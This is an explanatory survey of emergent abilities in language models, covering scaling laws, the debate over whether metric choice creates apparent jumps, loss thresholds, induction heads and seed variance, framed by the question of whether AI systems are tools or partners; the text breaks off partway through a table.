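# Emergent capabilities in foundation models and whether AI systems are tools or partners

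## What is meant by emergence, tool and partner

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some larger models can do things that smaller models could not do and that nobody had set as a goal, such as adding three-digit numbers. Researchers call these abilities emergent. People usually class a computer as a tool, a thing whose function somebody chose in advance, though others have described it as a partner since at least 1960. If a system can do what its maker neither specified nor tested, it is not obvious which description fits or who is responsible for the result.

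### How a language model learns

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, set to random values. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The procedure includes no rules of grammar or arithmetic, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that many people were surprised when it led to syntax, working code and the recall of facts.

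Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. For a single word it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a 50% chance, and about 3 if it gave it a 5% chance. Developers track the average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better.

This average falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the fall. It often has the form $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from earlier runs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper that brought the word "emergent" into common use for these systems, reports that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train small models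 first and use the curve to predict the loss of a larger one. But loss is an average over everything in the text, and three-digit sums make up very little of that, so a developer can forecast the next model's loss well and still not know whether it will be able to add.

Scale can be measured in parameters, data or computation, and these don't always increase together. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train, so whether it counts as "smaller" depends on the measure.

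Chance also affects training, so two runs with the same design and data produce different models. The starting weights are random, and usually so is the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. By changing only the seed, a researcher can check whether a difference between a small model and a large one comes from size or chance.

### Three claims behind one word

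Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Three-digit addition is a standard example. In Krakauer and colleagues' account, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The first two scores would have been a poor guide to the third. A straight line through them predicts roughly 30% for the largest model when plotted against the logarithm of size, and more than 100% when plotted against size itself.

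Wei, the paper's first author, later described other properties that people associate with the term. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* adds that the trainer never specified these abilities, having asked only for next-word prediction, and that nobody knows their full range, because nobody has tested every possible task. So an ability may appear suddenly with scale, be unspecified by the trainer, or be unknown until after release. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

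An ability can appear suddenly with scale even when researchers train models for it directly. Wei and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Nye and colleagues gave models further training on eight-digit addition and required them to write out their intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". The scratchpad helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more. The researchers had specified the behaviour and measured it themselves, so it was neither unintended nor discovered late.

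Recall of facts is probably the plainest case of an ability that is unspecified without being sudden. Nobody instructs a language model to memorise capital cities. Next-word prediction rewards it for doing so, and a larger model has room for more of them, so one would expect the score to climb by degrees, and a developer can easily check it before release. (Not every test of knowledge behaves this way. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 topics, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing.)

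Late discovery is harder to isolate with a real example. Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model, in 2020. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported that it could do zero-shot chain of thought, which is reasoning step by step without first being shown worked examples. But Wei and colleagues also list this among the scale-dependent abilities, so it satisfies at least two of the claims. An invented case is clearer. Suppose a developer trains a model to translate among forty languages, and quality rises smoothly with size, but nobody on the staff tries Basque into Tamil. After release, a customer tries it and it works. The developer specified translation and could have forecast the quality, but did not know the model could translate that pair.

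Abilities that appear suddenly make it hard to forecast what the next model will do. An ability that the maker did not specify weakens the claim that the maker chose the system's function, and the maker's safety tests and instructions cannot have covered an ability that nobody knew of at release. It seems best to use "emergent capability" on its own only for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and to state separately any claim that the ability was sudden, unspecified or unknown at release.

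Even the definition by scale has weaknesses. Wei, crediting the linguist Tal Linzen, concedes that almost any ability counts as emergent if the comparison model is small enough, since a model with two parameters can do nothing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises the opposite problem. If developers used only very large models, every ability would be present from the start, and the definition could not be applied because there would be no small model for comparison. The same paper criticizes the definition for describing the shape of a curve but not the mechanism, and for creating the false impression that only unpredictable abilities can be emergent.

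Krakauer and colleagues go further and doubt that either suddenness or lack of specific training has much to do with emergence as complexity science uses the word. In that field, a property is emergent when it permits a new and much shorter description that still predicts the system. For example, a physicist can forecast how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without following individual molecules, and this requires no abrupt change. On this view, showing emergence in a network that adds well would require finding that it had formed new, compressed internal representations and used them to get the answer. They would also want to separate this from cases such as quartz, whose electrical response to pressure arises from simple atoms that nobody trained. A language model takes in vast amounts of structure from its training text, so some of what looks like emergence may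 just be learning. This stricter use of the word is probably better for science, but it concerns the inside of the network, whereas a forecaster or a court will mostly care about what a system turned out to do and who could have known.

### Capability, disposition and role

Capability is what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it successfully (performance). The gap between them is one reason capabilities are discovered late, since a model that scores poorly with one prompt may succeed with another.

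Disposition is what a system tends to do. Researchers more often say "propensity", and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, prefer that word to "alignment" because they consider it more flexible and less loaded. In the usual model of ability, the chance of success rises as ability $\theta$ increases relative to the task's difficulty $b$, so more ability is always better. A disposition can be too strong or too weak. A financial adviser with no aversion to risk can ruin a client, and one with an extreme aversion never invests. Each test item therefore gets a band $[b_l, b_u]$, and the system should succeed when its disposition $\theta$ lies inside it. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, only the lower threshold remains, so a model of this sort can include the usual ability model as a special case. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports this relation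 between its model of propensities and a popular model of capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that dispositions add information. Romero and colleagues describe earlier work by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues on ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer as an expert without the necessary knowledge. Including this tendency affected predictions of performance on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. A habit of answering anyway would plausibly matter there, though it may well be irrelevant to a test of algebra.

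Measurement of propensities is still at an early stage. The new battery covers 28 of them, from risk aversion to need for power, on a scale from −3 to +3. One language model wrote the test items, each with an intended band on the scale, and another judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The two models' bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 items and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This comparison checks only the test items, not the propensities of any AI system.

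A system's role is what people use it for and how much they let it decide, so the role can change while the model stays the same. A model that sorts text into categories might use the same capability to suggest films to one company's customers and to rank patients by urgency in a hospital. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* notes that an assessment of that capability has a different significance in a critical field such as healthcare than in entertainment. The hospital could also change the model's role without changing its task, by no longer having a nurse review the ranking.

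### Tool, agent and partner

A tool has a function set in advance and acts only when somebody uses it, and people remain responsible for what it does. A partner shares a goal with another party, takes initiative and adjusts to what the other does. Calling something a partner does not imply that it is conscious or has legal rights. AI developers now use "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. It usually does this through a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.

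These three do not form a single scale. An agent that fixes software errors from a list overnight without consulting anyone has a good deal of autonomy but is hardly a partner. A system that suggests wording while a person drafts a contract, and revises its suggestions as the draft changes, may come closer to partnership even though the person makes every decision. "Tool" and "partner" mostly describe roles. Capability limits which roles a system could fill, and disposition affects how well it would fill them.

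The contrast between tool and partner predates foundation models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer Licklider (1960) began from what an earlier writer had called the "mechanically extended man", a system in which the human operator supplied all the initiative and direction and the machinery extended the arm or the eye. Licklider instead wanted a symbiosis like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, in which the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree.

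Licklider complained that the computers of his day required somebody to foresee every alternative. When an unforeseen one arose, the process stopped until a programmer extended the program. That was tolerable when a person could state the problem fully beforehand, but useless for working out what the problem was or for making decisions in real time. He imagined trying to direct a battle by formulating a question today, spending tomorrow with a programmer and getting a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week. He had also recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for instance by plotting graphs. He hoped people would come to think with a computer as they do with a colleague whose competence supplements their own.

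Two years later the engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He gave the example of an architect working at a screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect lays out the building, and when he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart compared a person's stock of such methods to a mechanic's tool kit, and called the digital computer a tool for personal use. He attributed intelligence to the whole system of a trained human together with language, methods and artifacts. To show how much an artifact shapes thinking, his group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he asked how record-keeping and careful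 argument would have developed in a civilisation with no better writing tool.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a recent review by Tong (2026), treats Licklider and Engelbart as the founders of opposed schools, one seeing the computer as a "co-equal" teammate and the other as a tool. The contrast has some basis, since Licklider described two unlike parties working together and Engelbart described one person with better equipment. But their texts are less opposed than this suggests. Engelbart also described cooperation between the human and the artifact, and he credited Licklider with the clearest general case for the modern computer as a working associate. Licklider did not see the machine as co-equal. He expected people to set the goals and evaluate the results, and the machine was to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in judging relevance.

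Licklider qualified that last point by saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate in the distant future. He saw partnership as an interim stage that might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

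## Sudden jumps with scale, and how the choice of score can produce them

Most of the evidence that abilities appear suddenly consists of graphs. Wei and colleagues gathered results from several families of language models, each made up of models with the same general design but different sizes. Each graph plots a family's scores on one task against the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if the score stays near the level of guessing up to some size and then rises well above it.

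The main model families were OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They ranged from 2 million to 540 billion parameters. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model gets no further training.

One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. LaMDA models needed about 68 billion parameters and $10^{23}$ FLOPs to rise above near-zero scores on the same test. On the MMLU exam, models with 70 to 280 billion parameters were the first to score well above chance.

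The most instructive case is probably Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ training FLOPs, later scored above chance without any such redesign, so the flat results at smaller scales had misled GPT-3's developers.

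These thresholds depend on the model as well as the task. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to chance, although it was smaller and took less computation to train. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Each point on their graphs also represents a single model, so part of a jump might come from the random seed used in training.

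### BIG-bench and its breakthrough tasks

Many of these tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of test problems that researchers built together and expected to be too hard for language models. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, reports that it has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Performance on tasks that depended mainly on knowledge or memory improved gradually and predictably with scale. Breakthroughs at particular model sizes occurred on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with "brittle metrics". A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and with a brittle metric, a small change in the output can change the score a great deal.

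BIG-bench's developers also defined numbers for the shape of a curve, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out. Take a family's scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in order of model size, and let $I$ be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

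Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Every step is 10 and the total rise $I$ is 40, so breakthroughness and linearity are both 4. If the models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50 instead, the median step is 1 and the total rise is 49, so breakthroughness is 49, while linearity is only about 2. High breakthroughness shows that the score jumped, but not whether the jump came from a change in the model or from the metric.

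Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye. Two of them had to agree on every task they labelled emergent, because deciding what counts as "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. They found that 58 tasks improved smoothly, 67 were emergent, 45 were flat, meaning that no model beat guessing, and 40 fitted none of these groups. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that jump. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence had been arithmetic problems. Tasks labelled "multi-step" were often still flat.

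Wei and colleagues also noted that exact string match, which gives a point only if the whole output is identical to the right answer, could make gradual improvement on long answers look sudden. To check, they measured loss on six of the emergent tasks. In all six, loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat, as BIG-bench's developers had found earlier. The small models had been making some kind of progress that the usual scores did not reflect, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict where the jump would come.

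### How steady improvement turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this into a precise argument and tested it. (The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024) reports.) They begin by assuming that loss falls smoothly with size. Write $\ell$ for the average loss per token and $N$ for the number of parameters, and suppose that

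$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{b}$$

for some positive constants $b$ and $c$. They use this formula for illustration, and the argument doesn't need that exact curve. Since loss is $-\ln p$, the probability that the model gets a given token right is

$$p = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the correct answer is $L$ tokens long and that the researcher gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

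$$p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^{L}.$$

For a ten-token answer, the chance of getting the whole answer right is about 0.1% when $p = 0.5$, 35% when $p = 0.9$, and 90% when $p = 0.99$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the chance of getting a single token right, but it multiplies the chance of getting the whole answer right by more than 350.

The table shows this for six imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before, on answers of ten tokens.

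| Model | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| B | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| C | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
| D | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 1.2 |
| E | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% | 0.6 |
| F | 0.03125 | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

Nothing special happens between any two of these models, but a researcher who had only A, B, D and F would see two models that apparently cannot do the task, one that sometimes can, and one that usually can. The number of wrong tokens, roughly $L(1-p)$, instead declines gradually from the first model to the last.

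The size of the test matters too. A model with $p = 0.5$ will produce a correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, and a graph would then show no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, and it affects exact match badly because $p^L$ is so small for weak models.

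The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is false, as they acknowledge. If a model's errors tend to fall in the same answers, it will get more answers entirely right than $p^L$ predicts. They defend the formula as an approximation whose curves look like the published ones. That seems fair for an argument about the shape of the curves, but the formula would be a poor way to predict an actual score.

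Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is often a single letter. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns more probability to the right option than to any other. A model that puts 24% on the right option and 26% on a wrong one gets no point, but it would get the point if those figures were reversed. The score on a single question therefore jumps. The average over a thousand questions would jump only if many of them crossed this threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

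### Changing the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on arithmetic. They had GPT-3 models (including the later InstructGPT versions) multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by accuracy, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By that metric, performance improved smoothly with model size. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to it, as the formulas predict.

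They then generated more test questions and found that every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, even when scored by accuracy. The smallest models could therefore do some arithmetic, but the earlier tests had too few questions to detect it. The evidence is strong for these two tasks because the models stayed the same, as did the outputs in the edit-distance comparison. However, it covers only four model sizes, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, which leaves few points for judging whether any curve is smooth.

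For BIG-bench as a whole, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published scores. If a model really gained an ability suddenly, most reasonable metrics should show it. But at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics ever showed a possible jump by the breakthroughness formula. The paper also checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, where jumps appeared under only 4 metrics. Multiple-choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of those jumps.

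The 92% is less decisive than it looks. It would need comparing with the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, because a very common metric will collect most of the jumps whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this worry by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways. They also point out that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, somebody was likely to find a few jumps by luck. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to 88,000.)

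"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the LaMDA family more directly, since its outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the paper rescored the outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the actual answer.

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. As they made their autoencoders larger, the average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then invented a metric that counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, and the same autoencoders appeared to gain the ability to rebuild images abruptly. They got similar results from networks that classify handwritten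 characters when they gave credit only if a network identified every character in a group correctly.

The vision experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced every jump in language models. People also apply the label "emergent" loosely. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues compare their autoencoder's results with a published jump on a BIG-bench task about the periodic table, which Wei and colleagues list among the tasks that improve smoothly.

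The paper explicitly leaves open whether large language models can have emergent abilities. It claims only that some earlier reports of them appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support so broad a forecast, because they covered only existing tasks and models.

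### Whether the whole answer is what matters

Wei replied that exact match measures what people want on many tasks. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit does not help establish whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it is arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, treats 6,428 and 9,438 as equally close to 6,438 because each has one wrong digit, although one is off by 10 and the other by 3,000.

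This reply accepts most of the mathematics but disputes its importance, and it seems right about usefulness. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to long tasks, where a model must get every step right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the longest task the model completes half the time has $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. That is about 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. An improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can therefore make a large difference to the work people can hand over. Real models do not keep a constant accuracy from step to step, and they sometimes correct their own mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

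Wei conceded that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Some later work does better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), for example, describes PassUntil, a method that uses much smaller models to predict a larger model's chance of solving individual problems.

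Graphs of emergence usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the size. Some critics had suggested that the jump would disappear on an ordinary scale, but when Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results that way, the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Other critics pointed out that one additional parameter could hardly turn a failing model into a good one, so every curve would be continuous with enough intermediate sizes. Wei thought this reasonable in theory, but the flat stretch would remain, and extending it would still give the wrong forecast.

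Some of his evidence challenges the metric explanation. Wei and colleagues rescored three emergent tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps still occurred at the same model sizes. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, fell sharply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token rose slightly.

A better example is transliterating text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task has a large kink at about the model size where the score rises. The $p^L$ argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly, so it can't explain the kink. Wei also mentions tasks on which larger models do worse for a while and then suddenly much better. If $p$ rises with every increase in size, $p^L$ does too, so the formula can't explain the initial decline.

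### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most systematic reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same general architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions. For the three main models, of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they also tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens during training, so they could plot a curve of score against loss for each model.

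Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time. On 8 of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. The 28 smaller models in the study, which trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

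Du and colleagues then tried continuous metrics on the two exams. The probability that the model gave to the right option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before loss fell to 2.2, but they argue that this early improvement is not progress on the questions.

Their argument is easiest to follow with two models that ignore the question entirely. Each question has four options, and each letter is correct equally often. One model always puts 100% on option A. It is right a quarter of the time, with a Brier score of 0, and wrong three quarters of the time, with a score of 2, so its average is 1.5. The other always puts 25% on each option, and its score is always

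$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

A lower score is better, so the second model looks twice as good, but it has learned only that no letter is favoured. A model can score 0.75 without reading the question, so only a score below that is an improvement. In the experiments, the score fell below 0.75 at the same loss at which accuracy began to rise.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result, in which Schaeffer and colleagues showed four tasks whose jumps vanished under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect, from the plotted values, that each score was divided by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four, and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing. The smooth curves would then mostly show models that knew nothing useful about the questions.

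As a model gets better at producing plausible answers in general, the right and wrong options can both become more likely without separating. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-bench tasks that improve steadily with 6 that show breakthroughs. On the breakthrough tasks, performance rose steeply once perplexity on general text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1, since perplexity is $e^{\ell}$). In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. A metric based only on the right option could have changed smoothly throughout, without showing that the gap had started to widen.

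On the strength of their results, Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If $\eta$ is the threshold, the score above chance is zero while $\ell \geq \eta$ and rises as $\ell$ falls below it. This also accounts for the older graphs. With a fixed amount of training text, loss follows $\ell(N) = \ell_\infty + (N_0/N)^b$, where $\ell_\infty$, $N_0$ and $b$ are constants, so crossing the threshold requires a model of at least

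$$N = N_0\,(\eta - \ell_\infty)^{-1/b}$$

parameters. It would also explain why LaMDA and GPT-3 left chance at different sizes, since different data and training can bring a model to the threshold sooner or later. But the number 2.2 belongs to this experiment. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so neither 2.2 nor the 2.1 from the BIG-bench comparison tells anyone where another developer's model will change.

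Du and colleagues found that performance stayed flat and then climbed gradually, not instantly. This is a problem for the claim that thresholds are only artefacts of metrics, and extrapolating from the flat part would miss the climb. However, they used continuous metrics only on the two exams. For the mathematics problems they counted exact answers, so the $p^L$ argument could still explain some or all of that threshold. They also don't know why the exams have a threshold. The multiple-choice format alone isn't responsible, because RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the beginning. They suggest that the exams are harder.

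Later work has mostly settled between the two positions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures of a model's output, including the length and variety of its words. It follows one model over time rather than comparing models of different sizes, so it can't confirm the jump in any particular graph from 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases, and that researchers still cannot say in general which changes in behaviour come from changes in internal mechanisms.

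### How far the metric argument reaches

The argument about metrics concerns the claim that abilities appear suddenly with scale. Where it succeeds, the jump disappears under a different score, and sometimes the smaller models turn out to have had a little of the ability already. The argument doesn't address whether the trainer specified the ability, since arithmetic that improved evenly would still be a by-product of next-word prediction.

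It also does not settle whether anyone knew of the ability at release. A continuous metric and a large test set can reveal a weak ability early, but only if someone has thought to test for it. Predicting an ability requires a test for it, a metric that tracks progress on the task itself, and a way to convert that metric into the result that matters.

Even the definition by scale partly holds, because whether an ability counts as "absent" or "present" depends on the use. For most purposes, a model that is right once in a thousand attempts cannot do the task and one that is right 90% of the time can, even if accuracy rises smoothly between them. But the weaker model can still be useful when someone can make many attempts and check each one, as when guessing a password. If its attempts are independent, a thousand of them will produce at least one success about 63% of the time.

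## What changes inside a model when an ability appears

A graph of scores against model size can show that a large model does something a small one cannot, but not what is different inside the large one. Researchers investigate this in two main ways. They compare copies of a model, called checkpoints, saved during training just before and just after an ability appears. They also repeat the training run with many random seeds and count how often the ability appears.

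### Attention and induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and keep a list of numbers for every token. Attention is the step that carries information from one token to another, and each layer does this with several attention heads. For token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, and for every token $j$ up to that point it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. Leaving out a scaling constant,

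$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The weights for each token add up to 1, and the full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. A head with roughly equal weights mixes information from the whole text, while one that puts almost all its weight on a single earlier token copies information from that token. These patterns develop during training without anyone assigning them.

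*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the first well-studied case of an abrupt change in these patterns. An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore carries a record that "Mrs" came before it, and the induction head can match that record to the new "Mrs". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a memorised list of common phrases. A model with one layer can't normally do this, because no earlier head has recorded which token came before.

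To measure the effect, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference measures how much the model gains from having more text to draw on, which they call in-context learning. It was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the total loss curve had a small bump then, which is unusual for a single ability.

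This jump came with more training rather than greater size. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters ended with about the same gain, and only the one-layer models lacked it. The new mechanism also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. They also replaced each key $k_j$ with a blend of $k_j$ and $k_{j-1}$, so that a head could use the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. They had no removal experiments for their largest models, and mainly showed that the heads formed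 at the same time as the improvement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that both copied random sequences and matched words across languages. The mechanism may therefore support more than literal repetition, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much.

The change may be less abrupt in its individual parts. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a small labelling task with five possible labels, two of which appeared in each prompt. The model first learned to guess between those two, and its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many heads develop the behaviour gradually in such controlled experiments, and their combined effect produces the sharp improvement. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the process to a model with 19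 adjustable quantities. Three of them grew to form the induction head, and training only those three produced the same drop in loss slightly sooner.

An internal mechanism can also develop well before it is visible in the model's answers. In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeds. Researchers studying this in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) found that the general method had been forming throughout the delay, while the network still relied on memorised answers. They did this by identifying the finished mechanism and then tracing it back through checkpoints saved during training, which is much easier than recognising an unknown mechanism as it forms.

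### What happens when only the seed changes

Most graphs of emergence include one model per size, so they can't show what a second training run would have scored. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. A model that has learned a general method of addition should handle the extra length. To make this feasible, they had the models write each sum backwards and gave them hints marking the digit positions. They changed model size by varying either the number of heads per layer or the number of layers, and trained 200 models at each size with different seeds.

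At many sizes, the scores formed a low group and a high group. Every model failed at the smallest size. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had two heads per layer or, in the experiments on depth, three layers. Beyond that point, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually. The most common score jumped only at a larger size than the one where successful runs first appeared, so a researcher who trained only one model per size could conclude that addition requires a much larger network than it does.

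These scores counted only fully correct answers, a rule that can produce jumps by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each answer $x$ in a test set $X$, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and then averaged:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i\, \ell_i(x).$$

They chose the worst token because one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over all the digits would hide that error. The two groups were still visible, especially where successes and failures were more evenly balanced.

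A steadily rising chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose a failed run always scores 5% and a successful one always scores 90%, and two laboratories each train one model at each of six sizes.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Most common score | Laboratory A's single run | Laboratory B's single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
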